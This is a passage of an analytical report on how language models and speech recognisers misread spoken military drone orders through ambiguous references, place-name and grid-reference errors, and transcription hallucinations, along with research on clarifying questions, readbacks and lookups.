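*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers vary, rather than by its stated confidence. The model received the same command 15 times with different worked examples and a reshuffled list of objects. If "pick a block" led to the yellow block, then the red, then the blue, the system treated the command as unclear. It then asked the model whether the robot could do the task at all, and generated a question only if the answer was yes. This check would be useful to a drone unit, because asking which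 bank of the river a vehicle should drive to is pointless if it cannot cross. The best model sorted commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible with 71% accuracy, and the other two reached 56% and 45%. Park's team accepted some needless questions by setting the uncertainty threshold at a level that about a fifth of the clear commands would exceed.

The consequences of a mistake in surgery are closer to those in military use. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) prompted one model in five ways, each looking for different problems, such as vague wording or a danger to the patient. The model scored each instruction from 0 to 10 under each prompt. They then used conformal prediction to classify the instruction as ambiguous or not, based on the average score and how much the five scores disagreed.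 A typical instruction the method should flag is "Adjust the position slightly and proceed."

With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the detector was right on 33 of 40 instructions, or 82.5%. It caught 17 of the 20 ambiguous ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 clear ones. With Llama 3.2 11B it was right on 70%. Both models caught only three of the five ambiguities that endangered safety, which matter most. Because the test had only 40 instructions, Gemma's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. The paper also describes a calibration set of 40 instructions, and it is unclear whether these were the same ones used in the test. If they were, the measured accuracy is probably too high.

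Half of those test instructions were ambiguous, which also makes the detector look better than it would if ambiguous orders were rarer. Suppose only one order in ten needs a clarifying question. Out of 100 orders, the same detector would flag eight or nine of the ten ambiguous ones and 18 of the 90 clear ones, so about two-thirds of its questions would be unnecessary. Davila and colleagues also worked from text alone. Their method might flag the word "slightly", but it can't detect that there are three white trucks.

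### What people asked when they played the robot

The US Army Research Laboratory has a large record of what a competent listener asks. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) contains 278 dialogues in which 93 volunteers, the "commanders", gave spoken instructions to a distant robot exploring a house-like building. In most of the dialogues, one hidden experimenter interpreted the instructions and replied by text, while another drove the robot. The commanders had a map that grew as the robot moved and could request still photographs, but they had no live video.

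*Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2018) explains that the stand-in required every instruction to have a clear action and an end point. When told to "move forward", the stand-in therefore asked how far. By the same rule, a model ordered to watch the white truck should ask how long, because the order gives a start time but no end. Few of the detectors above would detect the missing end time, since they mainly check whether an order could refer to more than one object or action.

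Other questions came from what the stand-in could see. When one commander sent the robot "through the doorway", the stand-in replied that there was more than one and suggested the one on the left. This question works well over a radio because it explains the problem and needs only a short answer. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) examines at length another exchange, in which a commander ordered the robot down a hallway "underneath the overhead light". The commander was looking at an old photograph, and the robot had since moved. The stand-in answered that no overhead light was in view and offered a new picture. Asking "which light?" would not have helped. Likewise, if the white truck in a drone's orders has driven off, a list of the remaining candidates would be the wrong reply.

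The team later replaced the stand-in's keyboard with buttons for prepared replies. Marge (2019) reports in *Towards Natural Dialogue with Robots* that only 11 of 926 exchanges needed the fallback "I'm not sure", and that exchanges per trial rose from 34.4 to 46.3. In a narrow task, then, a small set of prepared questions covers nearly everything and saves time.

Replacing the stand-in with software went less smoothly. The software, which predates today's large models, combined speech recognition with a classifier that matched each instruction to a known one. Over 30 dialogues it sent commanders 6,215 messages, compared with between 1,779 and 3,370 in samples of the same size from the earlier experiments. The commanders' vocabulary shrank from at least 661 different words to 320. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings increased and that people switched to simpler terms. Simpler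 orders may well be less ambiguous, but a soldier who has learned to keep orders short may also leave out the detail that distinguishes one truck from another.

The setting resembled a military one in that communications were poor and the robot was far away. But the search was indoors, there was no enemy, and the people involved had nothing to do but answer questions.

### The price of a question

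Timestamps from the doorway exchange show that about 60 seconds passed between the commander's first words and the robot's report that it was moving. The commander started to answer the robot's question about three seconds after it appeared, and the stand-in's work took up most of the remaining time. Software could do that work much faster, so asking an attentive person a question need not take long. However, a soldier under fire might not answer for minutes, and a truck at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in one minute.

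Sometimes a model cannot ask. A unit may have ordered radio silence because a transmission can give away the sender's position, or a drone may have lost its link. KnowNo has no rule for this case because it assumes that a person will choose an option or stop the robot. Its list of remaining options would still be useful. If a drone has been told to watch a truck and the order could mean truck A or truck B, it could look for a spot from which it can watch both until the link returns. If the order is to attack, the equivalent is to hold fire, since no strike would be right under both readings.

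Software can also try to resolve an ambiguous instruction using other evidence. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a language model work out what the instruction "Stay away" referred to by comparing a path that a person had demonstrated with the shortest one. If the demonstrated path curved around a laptop, the laptop was probably the thing to avoid. A drone might use the route of an earlier patrol in the same way. But the model is still guessing instead of asking, and it can be overconfident about this guess too.

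A model can also act while admitting doubt, which requires less from the soldier than a question does. When Bonial and colleagues labelled the robot's replies, they distinguished promises to comply from replies that showed uncertainty or offered only to try. Replies of the second kind leave room for a correction but don't depend on one. A drone could fly towards truck A and report that it was unsure. That is reasonable for surveillance, where the soldier can redirect the drone, but unacceptable once a weapon is on its way.

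Frequent questions also tire the person who answers them. If the screen lists the options in order of confidence and a busy operator habitually taps the top one, the result is the same as if the robot had never asked. In the KnowNo kitchen, the robot would then choose the right plan 62% of the time instead of 87%, and the record would still show that a human had approved every doubtful case.

### Questions and readbacks

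The software asks a question only when it detects uncertainty in its interpretation, but it can send a readback for every order. This gives the operator a chance to catch a misreading that the software did not flag as uncertain. Each readback takes some of the operator's attention, and it works only if the mistake shows up in what the operator sees. The table compares a text readback of the structured task with one that marks the chosen objects on a map or live image.

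| Mistake | Readback in words | Marked map or image |
|---|---|---|
| "North bridge" becomes "south bridge" | Visible | Visible |
| The software invents an end time | Visible | Hidden |
| The ban on crossing the river is missing | Visible, if the operator notices a gap | Hidden, unless the map shows limits |
| The wrong one of three white trucks | Hidden | Visible, if the operator can tell them apart |
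| Another bridge with the same name | Hidden | Visible |
| "Left of the bridge" from the drone's side | Hidden | Visible |
| "Contact" means a sighting to one and gunfire to the other | Hidden | Hidden |
| A truck that the software failed to detect | Hidden | Hidden, unless the operator spots it |

Repeating the order exactly is the least informative readback, since it shows only that the software received the words. A form with fields is better, because any end time the software invented has to appear in one of them. For "contact", the software would need to state its interpretation, for example that it will cross the river if Bravo Two reports seeing the enemy.

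*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), a system unrelated to the earlier one of that name, reads a request back as a picture. A person gives it a photograph and a vague request such as "tidy the desk up". A chatbot asks where things should go until it has enough detail, and an image generator then draws the finished scene for the person to check. Six people used it on three household scenes and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the final picture matched their intention. The average was 2.90, against 1.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 working without questions. When Gemini drew the scene from the chatbot's clarified instructions, the average was 2.97, so the questions probably account for most of the gain.

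The work dates from early 2025, and current image generators would probably do better. Every request in the test was vague, so the results don't show whether the chatbot would have held back when a request was clear. A generated picture would also be a poor readback for a drone, since it could show a convincing white truck that doesn't exist.

The drone could send the operator a frame from its camera with a number on each white vehicle, which would serve as both a question and a readback. The operator could pick a truck, or point out one that the software had missed. This would require enough bandwidth for a picture, and the picture would be out of date as soon as the trucks moved. The drone would have to keep track of which truck had which number while it waited for the answer.

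## How accurately do models turn place names and grid references into locations?

Numbering the trucks on a screen helps only if the drone has flown to the right bridge. The example order calls it "the north bridge", so software has to turn those words into a location before the drone can search for a truck nearby.

Turning place names and grid references into locations can involve three tasks. Toponym disambiguation means choosing which place a name refers to, since many places share a name with others. Geocoding means finding the coordinates of the chosen place. Conversion means rewriting coordinates in another format, for example from latitude and longitude into a military grid. Models do some of these tasks well and others badly, and the remedies differ. An order that gives a grid reference needs no disambiguation or geocoding, but a reference with a wrong digit still refers to a real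 location.

### What one wrong digit does

NATO uses the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS) to name squares on the ground with letters and digits. For example, 4Q FJ 1234 6789 is a square on the Hawaiian island of Oahu.

```
4Q     grid zone, normally 6° of longitude by 8° of latitude
FJ     a square within that zone, 100 km on each side
1234   easting: 12,340 m from the square's western edge
6789   northing: 67,890 m from its southern edge
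```

With four digits in each half, the reference identifies a square ten metres across. With three digits the square would be 100 metres across, and with five it would be one metre. The table shows how far the location moves when one digit of the easting is one too high.

| Easting | Wrong digit | Location moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 2234 | First | 10 km |
| 1334 | Second | 1 km |
| 1244 | Third | 100 m |
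| 1235 | Fourth | 10 m |

A digit that is off by five moves the location five times as far. If the wrong digit is random, the average shift is nearly four times the figure in the table. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Military Topographic Map I*, a course text for new officers, sets the goal of arriving within 100 metres of an objective with a map and compass. By that standard, an error in the last digit hardly matters, but an error in either of the first two is a clear failure.

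Software can catch some errors in the letters of a grid reference. Column letters run from A to H in zone 4 and from J to R in zone 5, so a program can reject 5Q FJ as nonexistent. It would accept 4Q GJ in place of 4Q FJ, however, because 4Q GJ is a real square 100 km to the east. A program can't catch errors in the digits this way, because any eight digits name a real square. For example, swapping the easting and northing in 4Q FJ 1234 6789 gives a valid reference about 79 km away.

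Soldiers also shorten grid references to digits such as "1234 6789" when the whole unit is working inside one 100 km square. The same digits recur in every other square, so software has to supply the missing letters that identify the square. This is easy in the middle of a square but risky near its edge, where the unit may be operating in two squares at once.

### Converting coordinates and recalling places

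*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 17 kinds of task involving coordinates. Most questions used cities with more than 15,000 people. The models had no map, calculator or other tool. The researchers did not prompt for step-by-step reasoning and set the GPT-5 models' built-in reasoning to low, but the instructions let every model show its working.

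Converting coordinates between decimal degrees and degrees, minutes and seconds was one of the easier tasks for the models. Their accuracy was between 97% and 100% in every region of the world in one results table, but averaged 88% in another. Most of GPT-4.1's errors were differences in the number of decimal places, such as "30.43" where the answer key had "30.4", so stricter marking may explain the gap.

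A few errors were more serious. GPT-4.1 got every number right when converting one position in southern Somalia, but it swapped the letters N and E. Software that relied on the letters would place the point in southern France, about 6,000 km away.

These scores probably do not cover MGRS grid references. Truong and colleagues' project page lists MGRS among the formats in this task, but the paper's description of how they built the task mentions only decimal degrees and degrees, minutes and seconds.

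The nearest evidence comes from a harder task, in which models converted coordinates between latitude/longitude and either UTM, the metric grid behind MGRS, or Web Mercator, the projection many online maps use. The average score was 39%. GPT-5.1 scored 91%, and Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 4%. Errors were far more common with UTM than with Web Mercator, so the average for UTM alone was probably lower. When Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the UTM position of Ngong in Kenya, it gave an easting 25 km off and a northing with a missing digit, which alone moves the point almost 9,000 km.

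A language model does not need to do this arithmetic, because the conversion is a fixed formula that ordinary mapping software applies correctly. The 39% figure is therefore mainly a reason to avoid designs in which the model writes out the converted coordinates itself.

Models were much worse at recalling which city lies at given coordinates. The 14 models named the city correctly only 7% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 23%. The average was 14.7% for cities in North America, 8.3% in Eastern Europe, 5.0% in the Middle East and 2.6% in South Asia. Naming the country was far easier, and models scored between 59% and 97%.

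Strict marking explains part of this. The correct answers came from GeoNames, a free worldwide database of place names and coordinates, which gives each city a single point. A model that named the neighboring suburb got no credit. But the models also tended to replace a small place with a bigger one nearby. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a state capital.

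Models also tend to favour famous places when the question gives only a name. When GPT-4.1 was asked which of five towns was the geographic outlier, it took Rye to be the town in southern England, but the intended answer was Rye in Australia. Nothing in the question pointed to Australia, so many people would have made the same guess. A soldier near the Australian Rye would have no reason to add the country, and a model given only the name would probably choose England.

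An order usually requires a model to turn a name into coordinates, the reverse of naming the city at a given point. Truong and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models a city's name and latitude and asking for its longitude. One question asked about a San Diego at 10.3° north, which rules out the one in California. Models came within 0.1°, or about 11 km at the equator, 8% of the time, and the best model did so 12% of the time. The models ran with settings meant to make answers repeatable, so these scores don't measure how much a model's coordinates vary between runs.

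The models' highest place-name score in the benchmark was 99.5%, for picking the right one of four places with the same name. Each question supplied the coordinates and the four options, so a model could match 39.8° north, 89.7° west to Springfield, Illinois with only a rough idea of where Illinois is. The score doesn't measure how well models work out which Springfield a speaker means.

### Which place does the speaker mean?

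*Should We Ask an LLM?* (Welscher, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on that task, using 4,381 place names, each marked in the local news article it came from. A model had to work out from the article whether "Lebanon" meant, say, the country or the town in Connecticut, then output the country, the state or province, and the district or county. The score is F1, which here falls when a model answers wrongly or leaves the answer blank.

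| Level | Best model | Average of mid-sized models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| State or province | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| District or county | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The largest model, with 42 billion parameters, scored worst, so size alone did not help. Even the district scores may be somewhat too high. Welscher and colleagues matched names loosely so that "Clay County" would count as "Clay", which could also have counted some wrong answers as correct. About 3,300 of the names were in North America, the region whose cities the models in the other benchmark named most often. Finding the right district is also much less precise than finding the right bridge.

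The places that models missed most often include several of obvious military interest.

| Place | Level | Mentions | Average misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Country | 24 | 14.0 | 58% |
| Iraq | Country | 32 | 18.0 | 56% |
| Gaza | State or province | 24 | 19.7 | 82% |
| Gori, in Georgia | District or county | 25 | 22.5 | 90% |

Welscher and colleagues count only blank answers as misses and count wrong answers separately. They suggest that models missed Gori because they confused the country of Georgia with the US state. But that confusion should produce the name of an American county, which would be a wrong answer, not a miss. Their explanation could still hold if a model placed Gori in the US state and then left the answer blank because it could not name a county there.

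The answer format may also have caused some of the misses. Gori is a town in a district of the same name, and a model that had already output "Gori" as the place may have left the district field empty. Gaza, Jerusalem and Tbilisi, which come next on the list of missed districts, also share their names with the areas around them. Similarly, a model given "Iran" might have left the country field blank because the place was itself a country. Welscher and colleagues suggest geopolitical complexity as a likely cause, but that would not obviously explain why France, China, Alabama and Iowa are also among the ten most-missed places at their levels. Settling the question would require checking the models' answers, which the paper leaves to future work.

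The counts are also small. Iran and Iraq together account for 56 of the 4,381 names, so eight of the nine models could miss many of these and still score above 0.9 on countries overall. A handful of articles may contain all 25 mentions of Gori. The average of 22.5 misses cannot cover all nine models, because nine whole numbers cannot average 22.5. If it omits one model that never left the field blank, the miss rate across all nine is 80%, and lower if it omits more such models. The figures are a good reason to test models on places in Iran or Gaza before using them there, but they are too unreliable to use as error rates.

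For a drone, no location is better than a wrong one, because software can detect an empty field and ask the operator which Gori the order means, whereas a wrong district looks like a valid answer.

### "Two kilometres north of the bridge"

Orders often describe a place by its relation to another one. If the bridge is at 4Q FJ 1234 6789, two kilometres north of it is 4Q FJ 1234 6989, because the northing increases by 2,000 metres. But "north" could mean grid north or magnetic north, and where these differ by 10°, the two points are about 350 metres apart. "Two kilometres" could also mean a straight line or a distance along the road. The letters may need to change too. If the bridge were at northing 9900, the point would be in the next square north, FK, and software that kept FJ would place it 100 km too far south.

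Collectors who worked before GPS described in words where they found each specimen, so museums hold many location descriptions. A typical one is "21 km west of Opotiki, south of Wainui Road". Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) had models turn such descriptions into coordinates in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*.

On 500 labels from New Zealand, GPT-5 with its best prompt placed 59% within 10 km of the correct location and 10% within 1 km. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, placed 71% and 31% within those distances after fine-tuning on other New Zealand labels. On the full New Zealand test set, the fine-tuned model placed only 8% within 100 metres, the Marine officers' standard. A simple gazetteer program placed 23% within 10 km and 5% within 1 km on that set. It looked up the place names and averaged the positions of the largest cluster,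 so it ignored phrases such as "21 km west of".

When the prompt named the region, GPT-4o's average error fell from 476 km to 45 km, while its median error fell only from 9.1 km to 8.7 km. This suggests that naming the region mostly eliminated a small number of very large errors. An army can easily supply this information, since a unit knows its own area of operations. Doing so would keep a model from sending a drone to the wrong continent, but would do little to reduce errors of a few kilometres.

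The fine-tuned model did worse on short labels, coming within 1 km for 4% of labels under 30 characters and 32% of those over 120 characters. Longer labels tend to name more places, which helps narrow down the position. Soldiers learn to keep radio messages short, so their descriptions may be harder to locate.

Training on local data made a large difference. A model fine-tuned on labels from New York State placed 67% of them within 1 km of the correct location, while one fine-tuned on a larger set from the whole United States did so for 7%. GEOLocate, an older rule-based program, reached 27% on the national set. Some test labels probably resembled ones from training, since collectors may return to the same sites. Fine-tuning on questions from all over the world helped Truong and colleagues' model much less. The share of cities it named rose from 0.8% to 1.7%, but its score for telling apart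 places with the same name fell from 99.7% to 82.6%. An army would probably do better to train a model on its own area of operations, but it would need thousands of descriptions with known positions, which it is unlikely to have at the start of a war.

### What a lookup fixes

When a gazetteer or an online map supplies the coordinates, a language model only has to work out which name to look up and what to do with the result. Several studies have measured how much this helps.

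*Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) tested models' recall of locations separately from their reasoning. When three large open models estimated a place's coordinates from its name and country, each had an average error above 200 km. In a second test, the models received a description of the same place, such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", and the correct coordinates of the places mentioned in the description. Their average errors fell to between 36 and 92 km.

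Those coordinates came from links that already identified the right places. A real system has to find the places itself, which adds errors. When Masis and O'Connor used Google Maps instead of the links, one fine-tuned model's average error rose from 28 km to 152 km, and another's rose from 136 km to 241 km.

The models also misused correct coordinates. They often drew a box around all the places in the description, even though the location was somewhere between them. Some dropped a minus sign, which turns a longitude near Houston into one that runs through Tibet. They dropped the sign less often when they had coordinates to work from.

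Truong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to assume, wrongly, that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. It answered seven of ten questions of that type correctly, and all ten when the prompt included both cities' coordinates. In another test, coordinates raised its accuracy on travel and map questions from 76% to 82%, but that result covers only the 66 of 200 questions for which Google Maps had found every place. Drone software that relied on such lookups would need a way to handle places the map service could not find.

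*DisasterTD* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a disaster study, shows most clearly how a model and a mapping tool work together. The researchers used 1,000 photographs that people posted during Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. GPT-4o read the street signs, shop names and messages in each picture, and Google Maps turned them into coordinates. In a second version, software also compared the photograph with overhead and street-level images of each possible location. The last column covers photographs with one ambiguous name, such as a restaurant chain's.

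| Correct within | All photos, map lookup | All photos, lookup and images | One ambiguous name, map lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 47% | 72% | 30% |
| 500 m | 39% | 62% | 22% |
| 250 m | 37% | 58% | 20% |
| 100 m | 31% | 52% | 11% |
| 50 m | 28% | 47% | 10% |

Measured accuracy depends on how close an answer must be to count as correct. The same system is right about half the time if the limit is a kilometre and just over a quarter of the time if it is 50 metres. Looking up the names was a bigger problem than reading them. GPT-4o recognised 92% of the single ambiguous names correctly, but the lookup placed only 30% of those photographs within a kilometre. For example, it could return the exact coordinates of the wrong branch of a restaurant, on the other side of the city.

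Comparing images helped most with those ambiguous names, raising the share located within a kilometre from 30% to 65%. A drone could run a similar check on arrival by comparing its camera view with a stored picture of the bridge. The check needs recent pictures of every candidate bridge, and shelling can change a place beyond recognition. Houston is also very well mapped, and Yin and colleagues used only photographs with clear geographic clues. Unlike checking a photograph, asking the soldier can establish which bridge he meant.

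A gazetteer also records which district belongs to which province and country, and software can use this to narrow its search. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested this with five small text encoders, which match a name in its context to gazetteer entries. They compared searching all entries with working down from continent to country, province and district. On one set of news articles, an encoder called BGE placed 26% of names in the right country when it searched all entries and 84% when it worked down step by step.

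The step-by-step search did not reliably help with finer locations. On the same collection of local news that Welscher and colleagues used, an encoder from Google found the right country slightly more often with the search (56%) than without it (52%). But the share of its answers within 161 km (100 miles) of the correct location fell from 47% to 36%. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent provinces poorly, so the search can choose the wrong province and never reach the right district. These encoders are far simpler than a current chat model, and the gazetteer in the test stopped at district level, so the figures do not transfer to a drone. The same underlying problem still applies, because a structured search can only follow the choices that the model makes.

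Horde-Vo and colleagues note that gazetteers often leave out historical names, local names and versions in other languages. Soldiers also use hill numbers and nicknames that no public gazetteer contains.

The next table groups the errors by how a database lookup affects them, assuming that coordinates pass directly from the database to the drone without the language model copying them out.

| Error | After a lookup |
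|---|---|
| The model recalls the wrong coordinates for a known place | Gone, if the gazetteer lists the place correctly |
| A mistake in converting to MGRS | Gone, if ordinary software does the conversion |
| A missing minus sign, or N and E swapped | Gone |
| The wrong one of several places with the same name | Still there, now with exact coordinates |
| A name that the gazetteer lacks | A blank, or a similar name somewhere else |
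| A wrong digit in a grid reference from the operator | Still there |
| "North of" read from the wrong starting point | Still there |

Exact coordinates add to the danger because they make a wrong location look as trustworthy as the right one. A lookup for the wrong village can return a reference precise to one metre. Even when the coordinates are correct for the intended building, the record of its use can be years out of date.

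The results with a map lookup come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open models, which are all well behind the best current models. A newer model that can write and run code should rarely get a conversion wrong, and it could check several gazetteers before answering. It would probably also make better use of context. But if two villages near the unit share a name and the order fits both, even a better model can't tell which one is meant, and the right response is to show both on the map and ask.

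Armies can avoid much of this difficulty by marking places in advance, such as "point Echo" on a soldier's digital map. The difficulty returns when an order refers to something unmarked, which will happen often in a fast-moving fight.

Large location errors are also easier to catch than small ones. A small drone cannot fly from Texas to Tibet, and its software can reject any destination beyond its range or outside the unit's area. A village with the same name 15 km away passes both checks, and so does a grid reference with a wrong second digit. Models are most accurate at naming the right country, but this hardly helps when the drone cannot fly far enough to leave the country.

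## What goes wrong when the order is spoken?

If the speech recogniser changes a digit in a grid reference, looking up the reference correctly doesn't help. Such errors are more likely over a radio or near a running engine. Much of the research on speech recognition failures concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released for free in 2022. Newer recognisers can be more accurate, but most working systems still run Whisper, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

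### From sound to text

Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time and pads shorter clips with silence. It converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. One half of the network, the encoder, then condenses the spectrogram into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, is a language model that generates the transcript from those numbers and the text generated so far.

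After "Do not cross the", the decoder assigns higher probabilities to words such as "river" and "road", and the sound helps it choose between them. If an engine drowns out half of "river", the decoder can still use the earlier words to help identify it.

A preference for likely text makes unusual words harder to recognise, though. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current recognisers on English messages that one person read aloud, and all eleven got names right less often than other words. Most of the gaps could be due to chance. The clearest gap was for Deepgram's Nova-3, which got 81% of names and 91% of other words right when run without its custom word list option. The names were those of people, products and apps, and an unusual village name would probably be harder.

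### One word in twenty

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

```
word error rate = (substituted + dropped + added words) / words spoken
```

The example order has 20 words, if "1400" counts as one. Suppose the transcript reads "From 1400, watch the white truck near the Norris bridge. Do cross the river unless Bravo Ten reports contact." Two words are wrong and "not" is missing, so the word error rate is 3/20, or 15%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors.

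The next table scores five other transcripts of the same order, each with one kind of mistake.

| Change in the transcript | Word error rate | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| "the" is missing all three times | 15% | None |
| "1400" becomes "fourteen hundred" | 10% | None |
| "north" becomes "south" | 5% | The drone goes to the wrong bridge |
| "not" is missing | 5% | The ban becomes an instruction to cross |
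| "unless Bravo Two reports contact" is missing | 25% | The ban loses its exception |

The transcript that reverses the order has half the error rate of the one that only spells out the time. *SITAR* (2026) gives a similar example about booking a flight, in which deleting one "not" reverses the traveller's choice and deleting another changes only the reason for it. Either deletion produces an error rate of only 5.26%. *SMART* (2026) proposes scoring each error by its effect on the meaning instead, which would suit orders much better.

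*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences of transcription errors in medicine, using the same steps as a voice-controlled drone. Whisper transcribed 272 acted consultations, and a language model turned each transcript into a structured clinical note. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then judged the notes against facts that physicians had checked. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one example, the noisy transcript lost the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", so the patient appeared to report a rash. In another, two hours of pain became two days.

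### Words that nobody said

A misheard word usually sounds like the right one. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the sky" turning into "this guy". A hallucinated transcript has no such link to the sound, and may appear even when nobody spoke. An operator might guess that "Norris bridge" should be "north bridge", but couldn't tell from an invented sentence what the speaker said, if anything.

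Whisper produces such text partly because its decoder is a language model. Zolkepli explains that when the audio contains little evidence of speech, the decoder's learned preference for fluent text takes over. The training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand, made this worse. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues point out that some of the silence, noise and music in that audio may have come with unrelated text, which would have taught the model to link such sounds with sentences.

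Whisper has a filter for invented text. It discards a passage if the model estimates a high probability that nobody was speaking and also gives the text a low confidence score. Invented text often passes because the model can give it a high confidence score and estimate that someone was probably speaking.

The best-known measurement is a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which Zolkepli summarises. They ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper and found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. The clips came from recordings collected for research on aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses, and Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused longer. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

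A year later, Barański and colleagues gave Whisper 301,317 recordings with no speech, so any text it output was an error. It output words or numbers for 40.3% of them. The earlier 1% is a share of recordings of people talking, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Whisper had become worse.

The length of the recording strongly affected how often Whisper output text. In a smaller test with 200 sounds cut or joined to different lengths, it produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of 30-second clips. Radio messages tend to be short. The 62,000 police transmissions that Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* average under three seconds, and a soldier who presses the transmit button by accident might send only a second of noise.

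Most of the invented text would do little harm if it were sent to a drone. About 35% of it was "thank you" or "thanks for watching", which probably comes from video subtitles and matches no command. But about 1% was "okay". If a drone is waiting for the operator to confirm an order by voice, an "okay" that the recogniser produces from engine noise could approve the order. Having the operator confirm with a button would avoid this.

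### The cost of a quieter recogniser

The simplest remedy is a speech detector, a small program that removes the non-speech parts of a recording before they reach the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested one called Silero on speech with other sound before or after it. The share of transcripts with detected hallucinations fell from about 21% to 0.2%.

The detector can also remove real speech, especially whispers, and soldiers near an enemy may have to whisper. When Mansoor and colleagues put the Silero detector in front of Whisper, Whisper's word error rate on 16 whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. They then tested Whisper with the detector on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. The error rate was 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers.

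Some newer recognisers handle whispers well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 1.1% on those 107 whispered readings, although the passage is well known. Results on normal speech don't show which recognisers can do this. Zoom's recogniser and one of OpenAI's had almost the same error rate on the quiet messages (7.4% and 7.3%), but Zoom's left out 28% of the whispered words and OpenAI's only 1%.

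The position of the missing words can matter as much as their number. Two recognisers from AssemblyAI dropped the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. If a recogniser cut off the example order just before "unless", the transcript would end with "Do not cross the river", a complete sentence with no sign that words are missing.

Another approach is to retrain Whisper itself. In September 2026, Zolkepli reported a retrained version that, in a small test, produced words on 1 of 42 clips of room noise, compared with 26 for the original. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, it still produced words on 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

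Earlier attempts trained recognisers on noise paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli added 22,845 synthetic clips of a voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model had to learn to tell a spoken "thank you" from silence. The retrained model also transcribed more of these phrases correctly when they were spoken (83%, up from 70%), but it became somewhat less accurate on ordinary speech in English and other languages.

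Zolkepli also tested an existing Malay version of Whisper. Of five models, it output the least text on recordings without speech. But it also output nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated something, and it recovered only 41% of the phrases in the other test. It had apparently learned to output less text whether or not anyone was speaking.

This matters for radio procedure, because operators repeat important words in case the first attempt doesn't get through. A drone whose recogniser outputs nothing for "Stop, stop, stop" will carry on. Other models add repeats instead. In the worst 5% of the same clips, Whisper turbo, a faster version of Whisper, output at least 18 times as many repeats as the speaker had said.

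Barański and colleagues clean up transcripts with filters that delete repeated text, but these filters can also delete repetition the speaker intended, as in the digits "one one one four". If an operator says a grid reference twice and the two versions differ, the difference may be the only sign of a mistake, and a recogniser that merges the versions hides it. Software for military radio should keep both versions and compare them.

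Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, adjust the decoder's internal numbers while Whisper runs, without retraining it. They compared these numbers for noises that led to invented text and noises that didn't, then removed the part that best distinguished the two. This cut the average rate of invented text from 31.3% to 2.4%. A milder version, which makes the adjustment only when Whisper's output already suggests that nobody is speaking, reached 3.7%, but it still rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the model and the test. The researchers suggest flagging doubtful passages for review instead of deleting them. For a drone, that could mean asking the operator to repeat the order.

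### Air traffic, cockpits and military radio

In air traffic control, as on military radio, people talk fast over noisy channels, in set phrases full of callsigns and numbers. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team working for Singapore's air force fine-tuned Whisper on 37 hours of speech from controllers and pilots with Southeast Asian accents. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling, 2025) uses cockpit simulator and interview recordings of pilots who mix German and English.

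| Speech | Version of Whisper | Word error rate before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, Southeast Asian accents | Small | 122.6% | 9.8% |
| Air traffic control, Southeast Asian accents | Large v3 turbo | 119.7% | 11.8% |
| Pilots speaking German and English | Large v3 | 52.0% | 26.3% |

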